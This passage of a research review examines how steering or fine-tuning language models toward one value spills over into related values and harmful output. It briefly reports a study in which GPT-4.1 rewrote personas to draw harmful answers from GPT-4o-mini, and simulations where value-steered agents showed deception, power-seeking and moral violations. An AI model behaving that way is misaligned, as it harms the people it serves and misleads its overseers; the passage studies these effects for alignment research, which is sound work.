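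Yang and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model open-ended questions and had a judge score the answers. Abootorabi and colleagues had base models choose between two ready-made answers, which needs no judge but leaves no room for a balanced reply. To find out which difference matters, someone could run ConVA and an averaged vector on the same model and questions, then score the results both ways.

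Such a comparison should also vary steering strength, because *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that intended effects and side effects generally grow together. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a suitable measure, a slope that estimates how much each of about 50 behaviors changes as steering toward another gets stronger. The slope can be negative, so the same method applied to Schwartz's values would show decreases as well as increases.

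### Causal graphs of a model's values

Spillover that doesn't follow the circle could still follow a pattern if models link values differently. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and found that the heads related to different values partly overlap. It concludes that values in a model are neither uniformly aligned nor fully independent.

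*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* tried to map such links with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one value to another means changing the first should change the second. The researchers gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B a questionnaire on 17 values, including achievement, empathy and resilience. The models answered both without a role and in 100 roles, each defined by a name, gender, job and personality type.

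For every role, the researchers also strengthened 25 sparse autoencoder features one at a time, multiplying each by 100 at the words "your values" in the prompt. This gave 2,525 sets of scores per model. An algorithm then linked every pair of values, removed the links that the statistics didn't support, and worked out directions for the rest.

The researchers compared these graphs with a reference graph meant to represent human understanding, testing both on 25 new roles and different questions. The table shows how often other values changed when a given value changed, first for the inferred graph and then for the reference graph.

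| Model and steering | Values the graph expected to change | Values it did not expect to change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Gemma 2B, features | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.55 |

In all four tests, the values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. The inferred graphs did better, but the values they predicted would stay the same still changed about half the time. Only feature steering in Llama showed a large gap, with the values predicted to change doing so 74% of the time and the others 46%. The measure counts any change in a score, however small and in either direction, so some of these side effects may be noise.

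The researchers' conclusion that models' values are structured differently from human ones goes too far. GPT-4o drew the reference graph after a prompt to use Schwartz's theory and common sense. No human data went into the graph directly, and it may just be inaccurate. Only one of the 17 values, achievement, has the same name as one of Schwartz's ten, so the results don't test the circle.

The arrows may not show causes either. Algorithms of this kind usually assume that no hidden factor affects two of the values at once, but a role or a strengthened feature can easily be such a factor. If playing an energy manager makes a model rate both achievement and organization higher, the two will rise together even if neither influences the other.

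## Power, achievement and harmful behavior

The worry about power and achievement depends on three claims. The first is that steering a model toward either value lowers its benevolence and universalism. The second is that a model that gives less weight to other people's welfare then makes more selfish choices. The third is that those choices lead to more harmful output, such as insults, deception or help with crimes.

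The chain could hold for power but not for achievement. When one person gains power, someone else often loses out, whereas a surgeon or a violinist can succeed without dominating anyone.

The evidence that concern for others falls is also stronger for power than for achievement. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o toward power, universalism fell by 1.10, but prompting it toward achievement lowered benevolence by only 0.07. ConVA raised benevolence when the target was achievement. In the human priming experiment, achievement words made students volunteer less time, which is less helpful but not harmful.

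### Llama 2 with 154 value profiles

*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of how values relate to harmful output. The researchers trained 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, each on a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Ten profiles set one value to 6 and the other nine to 1, and four set all the values in one higher-order group to 6 and the rest to 1. For each of these 14 profiles, the researchers added the ten most similar profiles of real people from the European Social Survey.

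The training used value injection and about 8,000 arguments on social issues. On a value questionnaire, the models' ratings typically differed from their targets by about 1.4 points on a six-point scale, so the models matched the profiles only loosely.

Because each profile sets all ten values, this design can't show spillover from power to benevolence.

Choi and colleagues used four safety tests:

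- **RealToxicityPrompts:** 3,000 toxic sentence openings, which each model completed ten times. An automated classifier scored the completions for toxicity.
- **HolisticBiasR:** 17,700 sentence openings about people from various demographic groups. A classifier judged whether the completions were negative.
- **HEx-PHI:** 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 as the most harmful.
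- **BeaverTails-Evaluation:** 700 questions in 14 categories. GPT-4o marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

### Comparison with other kinds of training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on four datasets unrelated to values. The table shows the results of the first two tests. "Toxic" is the share of openings with at least one toxic completion in ten tries. "Negative" is the share of completions about people that were negative. "Biased" is the share of minority groups that got more negative completions than average.

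| Model | Toxic | Negative | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 2 | 17.0% | 7.6% | 94.4% |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% | 95.0% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% | 93.8% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% | 93.0% |
| Chat summaries (Samsum) | 17.6% | 22.4% | 94.3% |
| Value profile in the prompt only | 17.7% | 16.3% | 96.8% |
| Value training, average of 154 models | 30.9% | 18.5% | 95.7% |

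Choi and colleagues describe the risks in their abstract as slightly higher than with other fine-tuning. This description fits the bias scores, which hardly differ, but understates the toxicity result, which is 13 points above the worst control. The model trained on chat summaries did worse than the value-trained models on negative completions.

The toxicity gap could still come from something other than values. The value-trained models learned to argue about controversial issues, while the controls learned to follow instructions, fix grammar or summarize chats. Choi and colleagues found only five arguments that scored above 50% for toxicity, so the models didn't simply copy toxic text. But practice in taking sides may make a model blunter. Training on the same arguments with randomly assigned profiles would test this.

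The average also includes models trained to put benevolence or universalism first, so it can't show whether power or achievement caused the increase. And the increase may depend on model size. Choi and colleagues repeated the bias test with 56 profiles on two Gemma 3 models. Training raised the share of negative completions from 6.8% to 19.6% in the model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the one with 27 billion.

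### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues then used regression to relate each value in the 154 profiles to the share of harmful answers in each category. The table shows the four values that matter for the chain, in the 12 categories where at least one of the ten values had a significant link. Positive numbers mean a higher rating went with a larger share of harmful answers, and bold marks significance at the 5% level.

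| Type of request | Power | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | **+1.50** | **−1.17** | +0.16 | +0.64 |
| Discrimination | **+1.29** | −0.40 | +0.97 | +0.10 |
| Terrorism | **−1.50** | −0.11 | −0.20 | +0.95 |
| Violence | **−1.32** | +0.50 | −0.77 | +0.89 |
| Deception | +0.21 | +0.07 | −0.66 | **+2.45** |
| Child abuse | **−2.70** | −0.52 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
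| Illegal activity | **−2.21** | −1.32 | −0.28 | +0.83 |
| Physical harm | **−2.38** | −0.76 | −0.06 | +0.62 |
| Privacy violation | **−2.87** | −1.29 | 0.00 | +1.41 |
| Adult content | −1.51 | **−1.94** | −0.68 | +0.73 |
| Political campaigning | −0.74 | −0.69 | −1.45 | **+3.12** |
| Financial advice | −1.32 | −0.68 | +0.20 | +1.23 |

These numbers are regression coefficients, although Choi and colleagues call them correlations, and the paper doesn't state their units. If they are percentage points per point on the value scale, raising power from 1 to 6 would be associated with 7.5 percentage points more hate speech and 14 percentage points fewer privacy violations.

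The results mostly contradict the chain. Power was associated with more hate speech and discrimination, but with less harm in six other categories. Achievement had only two significant associations, both with less harm. Universalism was associated with more harm in all 12 categories, though only two of those associations were significant. Benevolence had no significant associations.

Many individual links could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues tested 250 coefficients, one for each pairing of ten values with 25 categories. At the 5% level, 21 were significant, where chance alone would produce about 12. At the 1% level, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The 154 models also form 14 clusters of similar profiles, so an ordinary regression overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Eight of the 21 links involve power, which is harder to attribute to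 chance, but most of those eight point toward less harm.

### Explanations from psychology

Choi and colleagues use findings about people to explain the links between values and harmful behavior. They suggest that power is linked to hate speech because insulting others can help assert dominance. Achievement depends on social approval, so a model that prioritizes achievement may avoid anything disreputable. They connect hedonism, which had four significant links with harm, to research on delinquency and risk-taking.

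Other links don't fit the human evidence. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Seddig and Davidov in which people who valued power were more violent, but in the models, power was associated with less violence. Choi and colleagues attribute the models' result to the training data, where people arguing from the value of power often say that violence must be prevented. They offer a tentative explanation for the link between universalism and deception and call for more research.

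The explanation for violence is plausible, but it suggests that the model picked up positions from particular debates, which weakens their conclusion that a model trained on a value profile behaves like a person with those values. A different set of arguments about power might have reversed the sign of the link with violence.

### Telling a model to disregard a value

Choi and colleagues also tried a prompt instructing the model to disregard a value linked to harm. They compared it with a general safety prompt on three kinds of request. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with the worst harm score under no added prompt, the safety prompt and the value prompt, in that order.

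| Model | Adult content (disregard self-direction) | Deception (disregard universalism) | Political campaigning (disregard universalism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, value-trained | 56 / 26 / 13 | 41 / 25 / 25 | 32 / 17 / 15 |
| Llama 2, untrained | 65 / 53 / 54 | 40 / 36 / 36 | 51 / 33 / 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 / 41 / 56 | 46 / 41 / 47 | 52 / 36 / 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 / 24 / 53 | 62 / 40 / 44 | 43 / 26 / 27 |
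| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 / 72 / 56 | 73 / 52 / 57 | 67 / 47 / 55 |

The value prompt worked best on the value-trained models. Choi and colleagues attribute this to those models' stronger value preferences. But the safety prompt also worked better on those models than on untrained Llama 2, so the training may have made them more responsive to any added instruction. Testing a prompt to disregard an unrelated value would help separate the two explanations.

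The value-trained models in this table all put the supposedly risky value first. Without an added prompt (the first number in each cell), they still gave the worst answers less often than untrained Llama 2 in two categories and about equally often in the third. Their higher toxicity in sentence completion therefore didn't make them more likely to fulfill these harmful requests.

None of these prompts concerned power or achievement. Telling models to disregard universalism usually reduced deception, the opposite of what one would expect if concern for others protected against harm.

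### Steering toward power or benevolence

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tests this more directly by steering Qwen2.5 7B with single-value vectors while the model plays the MACHIAVELLI text games. The table shows the change relative to the unsteered model.

| Vector | Power-seeking | Moral violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, unprompted | +6.6% | +9.0% |
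| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, unprompted | −3.2% | −9.8% |

More power-seeking is the intended effect of a power vector, so the rise in moral violations is better evidence of harm. Damage to the model probably didn't cause that rise, because the benevolence vectors reduced violations. The test covers only power and benevolence in one model, so it doesn't show whether achievement has the same effect as power.

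In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that work in three shared factories, exchange messages, give gifts and attack each other. An agent that can't cover its daily needs drops out. Prompts emphasized or removed one value at a time.

Removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly, while emphasizing power kept it low. The population changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or once about three quarters emphasized power. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also observed deception and power-seeking when they changed critical values this way.

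These results fit the idea that power and benevolence have opposite effects, but the effects of other values don't match their positions on the circle. Removing security also collapsed the community, although security is next to power. Population is also an indirect measure of harm, because it would be lower, even without any attacks, if agents chose fewer actions that make the community grow.

Steering a model away from altruism does not always make it more selfish. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers used an altruism vector to steer a model in games where it decided how much money to give another player. Steering toward altruism made the model more generous. Steering weakly away from altruism made it slightly more selfish, but steering strongly away made it offer more money again in two of the games. At such strengths, the model's reasoning often didn't match its choices,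 so the extra generosity may just be a sign that steering had damaged the model.

Steering can also increase some kinds of harm without increasing others. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), steering a model toward the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness increased exploitation, grandiosity and aggression. For instance, the model's score for retaliating after a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4. But it was no more willing to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. The Dark Triad is not a Schwartz value, though it overlaps with power, which also had almost no link with deception in Choi and colleagues' results.

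Raising a model's concern for others has mostly reduced harm. Besides the results for benevolence, models steered toward empathy refused more harmful requests, and training Qwen3 on a value profile lower in power and higher in concern for others made it less harmful in text games. But this concern can also have drawbacks. Arora and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate on factual and medical questions.

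### Achievement as task completion

Steering a model toward achievement might make it more harmful without reducing its concern for others. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, labeled 5,000 model responses to risky questions with the values they expressed. Achievement was especially common, more so than values such as security and benevolence, because models express it by completing the task. Steering toward achievement could therefore make a model complete more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones.

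There is little sign of this so far. Achievement was associated with less harm in most of Choi and colleagues' categories, and a study of personas also found a difference between achievement and power. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite personas and controversial topics to draw harmful responses from GPT-4o-mini. This succeeded in 72.4% of the cases built around power, compared with 41.9% for achievement, 44.3% for benevolence and 37.8% for universalism.

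These percentages describe cases that GPT-4.1 rewrote to bring out harm, not ordinary use. Each case includes one persona that holds the value and one that rejects it, and a harmful response from either counts. Some of the harm in the power cases may therefore come from personas that reject power.

### Testing whether lower benevolence causes the harm

Even if steering toward power both lowers benevolence and increases harm, the fall in benevolence may not be the cause. A mediation test estimates how much of the effect runs through it. The simplest version steers a model toward power at many strengths and fits two equations:

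B = aP + error

H = c′P + bB + error

Here P is the strength of the push toward power, B is the model's benevolence score, and H is its percentage of harmful answers. The product a × b is the part of the effect on H that comes from the change in benevolence, and c′ is the rest. If one unit of push lowers B by 0.5 points, and each lost point raises H by 4 percentage points, then the drop in benevolence raises H by 2 percentage points. If H rises by 5 percentage points in total, the other 3 have a different cause.

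The weakness of this test is that the researcher controls power but not benevolence. If strong steering damages the model, benevolence may fall and harm may rise without either causing the other. A better test would steer the model toward power, then add a second steering adjustment to return benevolence to its original level. If the drop in benevolence causes the extra harm, most of that harm should disappear.

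Because of circular spillover, raising benevolence should lower power, so the researcher would have to adjust both pushes until power stays high and benevolence returns to normal. A second push of the same size toward an unrelated value, such as tradition, would serve as a control. It would also help to lower benevolence alone, by as much as the push toward power lowered it, and see whether harm rises by a similar amount.

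Nobody seems to have run such a test for power or achievement. Choi and colleagues' results allow a rough check, and it doesn't support the chain. Only two harms, hate speech and discrimination, rose significantly with power. Benevolence and universalism both have slightly positive coefficients for these two harms, but the coefficients should be negative if lower concern for others were the reason for the rise.

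The vectors from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* would make a first test fairly easy. Writing v_P for the power vector and v_B for the benevolence vector, one can remove the part of v_P that lies along v_B:

v = v_P − ((v_P · v_B) / (v_B · v_B)) × v_B

The researchers could rerun the MACHIAVELLI games with this vector and check that it still raises power while leaving benevolence unchanged. If moral violations rose as much as before, lower benevolence would not be the reason.

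## Spillover among moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, divides moral judgment into a few basic concerns and sorts them into two families, whereas Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Measuring spillover among the moral foundations therefore helps show whether steering affects related values in general or specifically follows Schwartz's order.

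### Two families without opposites

The original theory has five foundations. Care is concern about suffering, and fairness is concern about justice and cheating. Researchers call these two *individualizing* because they protect individuals. Loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (also called sanctity) are *binding* because they hold groups together.

In 2023, Atari and colleagues split the fairness foundation into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) uses the 36-item questionnaire for the resulting six foundations, with each item rated from 1 to 5.

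Abootorabi and colleagues place equality in the individualizing family and proportionality in the binding one. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, average the two into a single fairness score. If a push toward loyalty raised proportionality, Abootorabi and colleagues would count this as spillover within the binding family, while Yu and colleagues would see a rise in fairness, which they place in the individualizing family.

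Unlike Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory has no built-in conflicts between values. It traces each foundation to a different problem in human evolution, which gives no reason to expect one to weaken another. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) notes that people who endorse the binding foundations can also endorse the individualizing ones.

Survey data make the prediction more specific. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports correlations from 1,282 Norwegians who answered the five-part questionnaire. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between these two groups are weaker, from 0.08 to 0.37, but all positive.

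If steering moved a model along the differences between these people, the expected change in foundation B after a change in foundation A would be

change in B = r × (SD of B / SD of A) × change in A

where r is their correlation and SD is the standard deviation. For a one-point rise in loyalty or care, this gives:

| Foundation raised by 1 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
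| Loyalty | +0.34 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.66 | +0.70 |
| Care | +1 | +0.55 | +0.41 | +0.19 | +0.38 |

A push toward loyalty should therefore have a clear effect on authority and purity and a small positive effect on care and fairness. A push toward care should raise loyalty almost as much as fairness, so it separates the two families less clearly. These figures describe differences between people, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of steering. Yu and colleagues also cite research by Atari and others in which the two families did not appear in every culture.

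### Similar directions within a family

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for foundations in the same family point in similar directions. They built 1,200 items from Reddit posts, 200 for each of the six foundations. They used only posts that at least three trained annotators had all labeled with the same single foundation. This avoids a weakness of their Schwartz test, where the same argument could serve as an example of several values.

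The six foundations form 15 pairs, seven within a family and eight across families. The table shows the average vector similarity within families minus the average across families, for the same base models and methods as in the Schwartz test.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| SAS | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| ODESteer | 0.050 | 0.038 |
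| OPT | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| COLD-Steer | −0.006 | −0.028 |
| BiPO | −0.029 | 0.023 |
| No steering | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The methods that use activations have gaps of about 0.04 to 0.10, while those that start from the output have gaps near zero. The methods split the same way in the Schwartz test, so the split doesn't depend on Schwartz's circle of values.

The evidence for the families themselves is weaker. Six foundations can be divided into a group of two and a group of four in only 15 ways, so even if the theoretical division scored highest, this would happen by chance one time in 15. Abootorabi and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the scores for other divisions. A single very similar pair could also produce most of the gap. If loyalty and authority were 0.7 more similar than every other pair, the score would be 0.10 even if the other foundations formed no families.

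Yu and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. They built vectors that contrast one foundation with another, then measured how well these separated Reddit posts about the two. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 of their models. Purity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the distance from authority was 0.07 for loyalty and 0.82 for purity. If spillover followed these distances, steering a model toward loyalty would also raise authority but have little effect on purity.

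Both studies describe how models represent the foundations. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how steering changes a model's choices only for Schwartz's values, so their similarity scores don't show that steering toward loyalty changes a model's judgments about authority.

### Steering one foundation and measuring the others

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to steer individual foundations in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They tried various one-sentence prompts on GPT-3 and, for each foundation, kept the one that raised it most relative to the other foundations. The prompt for authority was "You believe in traditional roles."

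Abdulhai and colleagues found no prompt that raised fairness without also raising care. A prompt about some people being more important than others, which seems to concern authority, had its largest effect on purity. They suggest that these pairs may be linked in GPT-3, which would fit the families. Because they selected prompts that raised one foundation above the rest, their final prompts probably produce less spillover than usual. They show the profiles in a chart without giving the numbers.

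Most later studies report results only for the foundation they target. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write and refine a short self-description that brings out one trait. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the average score for the targeted foundations from 7.99 to 8.97, but the study gives no results for the other foundations. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models toward each of five foundations, and the target's score changed steadily with steering strength in 68 of 70 cases. Their questionnaire covers all the foundations, but they report results only for the one they steered. Nobody seems to have published a study that fine-tunes a model on one foundation and measures the rest.

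Andersen and Dichas report a full set of scores. They built a steering vector from one pair of Norwegian sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added it to or subtracted it from a small Gemma 4 model. They also made vectors for each family. Scores range from 6 to 36, and the table shows how much each one changed.

| Push | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
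| Toward loyalty | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Toward betrayal | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Toward the individualizing family | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
| Toward the binding family | −17.6 | −11.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Most of the changes in the row for loyalty can't be due to loyalty, although the row by itself looks like strong spillover within the binding family. The push toward the individualizing family raised loyalty, authority and purity at least as much as the push toward loyalty did, and the push toward betrayal raised them too. Andersen and Dichas conclude that steering flattened the model's profile. Before steering, care and fairness were both at 34.7, close to the maximum, and the binding foundations were between 22 and 25, so flattening would lower care and fairness and raise the binding foundations.

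Comparing the push toward loyalty with the push toward betrayal cancels the effects they share. Loyalty was 4.7 points higher under the loyalty push than under the betrayal push, authority was 5.0 higher and purity 4.3 higher, while care and fairness were each about 3 points lower. This pattern follows the two families, although the human correlations predict that care and fairness would rise slightly. The result comes from one model and one pair of sentences, and uneven flattening could have distorted it.

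The same vector made two Qwen3 models give nearly identical scores for all five foundations. Andersen and Dichas chose the steering strength on a different model and didn't search for the best layer, so a more careful setup might work better.

Prompts worked better, but they targeted whole families of foundations. Switching from an individualizing to a binding persona changed the gap between the two family averages by 20 to 33 points in the three models that passed an attention check. The size of this change reveals little about how models link the foundations, because the conflict is explicit in the personas: one puts the individual above group interests, and the other puts the community above individual wishes.

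### Moral concern in general

Steering toward one foundation could also raise the others by making a model more concerned with morality in general. The model might then rate every moral question as more important.

Yu and colleagues' main vectors may have this problem. Each vector contrasts violations of one foundation with breaches of ordinary social norms, so it may partly encode the difference between moral and conventional matters. That part would be much the same for all five foundations.

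They also built a vector from the difference between care and authority, in which the general moral part should largely cancel out. Steering toward care along it raised universalism and benevolence and lowered tradition and conformity, each in 10 or 11 of the 14 models, as the link between the two theories would predict. General moral concern therefore can't explain all the effects of steering. But this vector raises one foundation while lowering another, so the result doesn't show what steering toward care alone would do. The Schwartz scores were also centered, so the declines are only relative.

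### Loyalty and the conservative persona

Another explanation is that steering toward loyalty makes the model answer like a typical conservative. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites research by Graham and colleagues in which liberals scored higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. A model that has learned this pattern could score higher on authority and purity when steered toward loyalty, even if it has no other association between them and loyalty.

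The explanations make different predictions about a push toward loyalty, provided the scores are not centered:

| Explanation | Authority and purity | Care and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the binding family | Rise | Change little or rise slightly |
| Moral concern in general | Rise | Rise about as much |
| Conservative persona | Rise | Fall |

The comparison of loyalty with betrayal in Gemma fits the conservative persona best, but that result is too fragile to settle the question.

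Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, provide broader evidence that moral steering affects models' political positions. They told each of 12 models that it agreed, or disagreed, with the questionnaire items for one foundation, then had it respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which places people on an economic and a social axis. The table shows the average difference in scores between agreeing and disagreeing with each foundation. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or toward social authoritarianism.

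| Foundation | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |

Foundations in the same family moved the models in the same political direction. The effect of loyalty on the social axis grew from 5.4 to 8.3 when the models had to choose answers that would appeal to a voter with those moral views. This suggests that the models have learned which political opinions tend to go with loyalty.

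The political shift could also result from the moral one. The Political Compass includes statements about religion and personal social values, so a model that gives more weight to authority or purity may agree with the authoritarian statements without taking on a political identity. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure the other foundations, so they can't show whether spillover between foundations happens through the political shift.

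Models change their moral choices when given a political identity. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tested them on dilemmas about whose lives to save. A conservative persona made models favor people of higher status, and a progressive one did the opposite. People's choices in these dilemmas, however, hardly depended on their politics. So if steering toward loyalty makes a model adopt a conservative persona, the spillover could be stronger than the links between moral foundations in people.

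Two other results count against the political explanation. When Yu and colleagues steered toward care and away from authority, only four of the 14 models described themselves as more liberal. Even in the most responsive model, the strongest steering moved the answer by about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. All four Llama models shifted on Schwartz's values as predicted without becoming more liberal. The main text of the paper presents the political results as matching the theory, but fewer than a third of the models fit it. Still, four of the instruction-tuned models didn't change their political answer at all, perhaps because they were trained to stay neutral, so a persona could affect their other answers without showing up in this one.

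The other result comes from a charity task that Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-3. The model donated an average of $24 when told that it was politically conservative, compared with $93 without a prompt, $98 with the authority prompt and $145 with the loyalty prompt. If the loyalty prompt had worked by making the model adopt the same conservative persona, donations should have fallen. However, that prompt was about sacrificing oneself for one's country, which could encourage generosity whatever the model's politics.

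A more direct test would fix the model's political identity, for example by telling it to answer as a liberal trade unionist, before steering it toward loyalty. If authority and purity still rose as much as they do without that identity, a conservative persona would be an unlikely cause of the spillover.

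## What circular spillover says about a model's values and about editing them

When a prompt tells a model to answer as a person who obeys all rules and laws, the model tends to rate values next to conformity, such as tradition, higher and values across the circle, such as excitement, lower. A person who cares about rules would answer in much the same way, and the prompt mentions neither tradition nor excitement. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the instruction as context and answers consistently even about values it wasn't asked to change.

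This is a good argument that a model can give a character coherent values, but it doesn't show that the model has coherent values of its own. Without an anchor, the same models either gave almost identical answers every time or rated items for the same value inconsistently, so Rozen and colleagues warn against treating them as individuals with coherent priorities.

A model with coherent values of its own would keep roughly the same priorities whether it was writing a news article or a video script, and it would act on the priorities it reports. Its trade-offs would also be consistent, so if it chose safety over freedom and freedom over tradition, it wouldn't choose tradition over safety. Circular spillover doesn't guarantee any of these properties, and coherence doesn't require circular spillover, since someone can care deeply about both safety and freedom and still settle conflicts between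 them the same way every time.

### Other explanations for the circle

The model may have learned from text which values go together. It may infer what kind of person would hold the target value and then play that person. Or the pattern may come from the way researchers measure values. These explanations can all be partly true, but each makes a prediction of its own:

| Explanation | Prediction |
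|---|---|
| Coherent values | The pattern appears without any character in the prompt, holds across tasks and shows in actions |
| Associations in text | Spillover follows how closely texts link two values, even where this departs from the circle |
| An inferred person | Spillover includes politics, tone and other traits of that person, and shrinks if the prompt fixes those traits |
| Measurement | Spillover shrinks when each question and each training example involves only one value |

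The best evidence for text associations comes from a study in which no model answered any questions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) turned each of the 57 items in Schwartz's questionnaire into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared the embeddings as if they were people's ratings. At first almost no items appeared as opposites, because the items share so much ordinary language. After the researchers subtracted the average embedding, the similarities between the 19 values accounted for 55% of the variation in the human data.

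The wording of the questionnaire therefore contains much of the human pattern. A model that rated items by how closely their meaning matched the prompt would produce a rough circle even if it had no priorities.

Similarity of meaning is a weaker predictor for opposites. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for this kind of analysis, compares embeddings of 50 personality items with the answers of 874,434 people. Across all pairs of items, similarity in meaning correlates with the human correlations at 0.46. Similarity rises steeply as the human correlation becomes more positive, but it also rises slightly as the correlation becomes more negative. Items that people tend to answer in opposite ways therefore have slightly more similar embeddings than unrelated items. If values behave like personality traits, text similarity should predict which values rise with the target better than which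 ones fall. A clear drop in opposing values on an uncentered scale would therefore count against similarity of meaning as the explanation for spillover, but most steering studies report only centered or relative changes.

A researcher could also test whether the human pattern predicts spillover once text similarity is taken into account. The partial correlation does this:

r(S,H | T) = (r(S,H) − r(S,T) × r(H,T)) / √((1 − r(S,T)²) × (1 − r(H,T)²))

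The 55% figure implies that, across pairs of values, correlation in people and wording similarity are themselves correlated at about 0.74. Suppose the observed spillover correlates with the human pattern at 0.5. If it also correlates with wording similarity at 0.6, its partial correlation with the human pattern, controlling for wording, is only 0.10, and wording explains nearly all of the match. If it correlates with wording similarity at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.43, and something besides wording must be contributing.

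Simple co-occurrence of words is a weaker explanation than similarity of meaning. Rozen and colleagues note that studies that counted value words in newspapers and social media did not find the circle. They suggest that a text can present both sides of a dilemma, so words for opposing values often appear together. They also suggest that language models may do better because they take context into account.

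Several results fit the idea of an inferred person. A name alone produced part of the circle in some models, and value prompts changed models' answers about politics and everyday behavior. If a model infers a whole person from a role, a role prompt should affect more values than a single internal feature does. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, a role prompt directly affected an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for a single feature.

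However, Abootorabi and colleagues found the circle in steering vectors from base models that weren't told to play anyone, and it was weaker after instruction tuning, so explicit role-play can't fully explain it. The circle could still come from a person the model infers, because pretraining teaches a base model to continue a text as its author would, and the model may infer the author's values from a few sentences.

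Measurement explains some of the circular pattern but probably not all of it. Han and colleagues found that each item in the 21-item questionnaire correlates with an average of 2.62 values in people. The questionnaire counts each item toward only one value, so this overlap doesn't automatically raise two scores, but it shows how hard it is to ask about one value alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues used more examples with a single label, the fit with the circle weakened but didn't disappear.

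No experiment has yet cleanly separated the effects of text associations from those of an inferred person. The two overlap because a model learns about people from text. The difference may matter less to a developer than whether the resulting values are stable.

### Whether trade-offs are consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the main case that models have coherent values. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a single ranking that could explain each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

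P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the difference in utility into a probability. It gives 50% when the two outcomes have the same utility and approaches 100% as x's utility rises further above the other's.

If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. Larger models' choices also fitted the formula better. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

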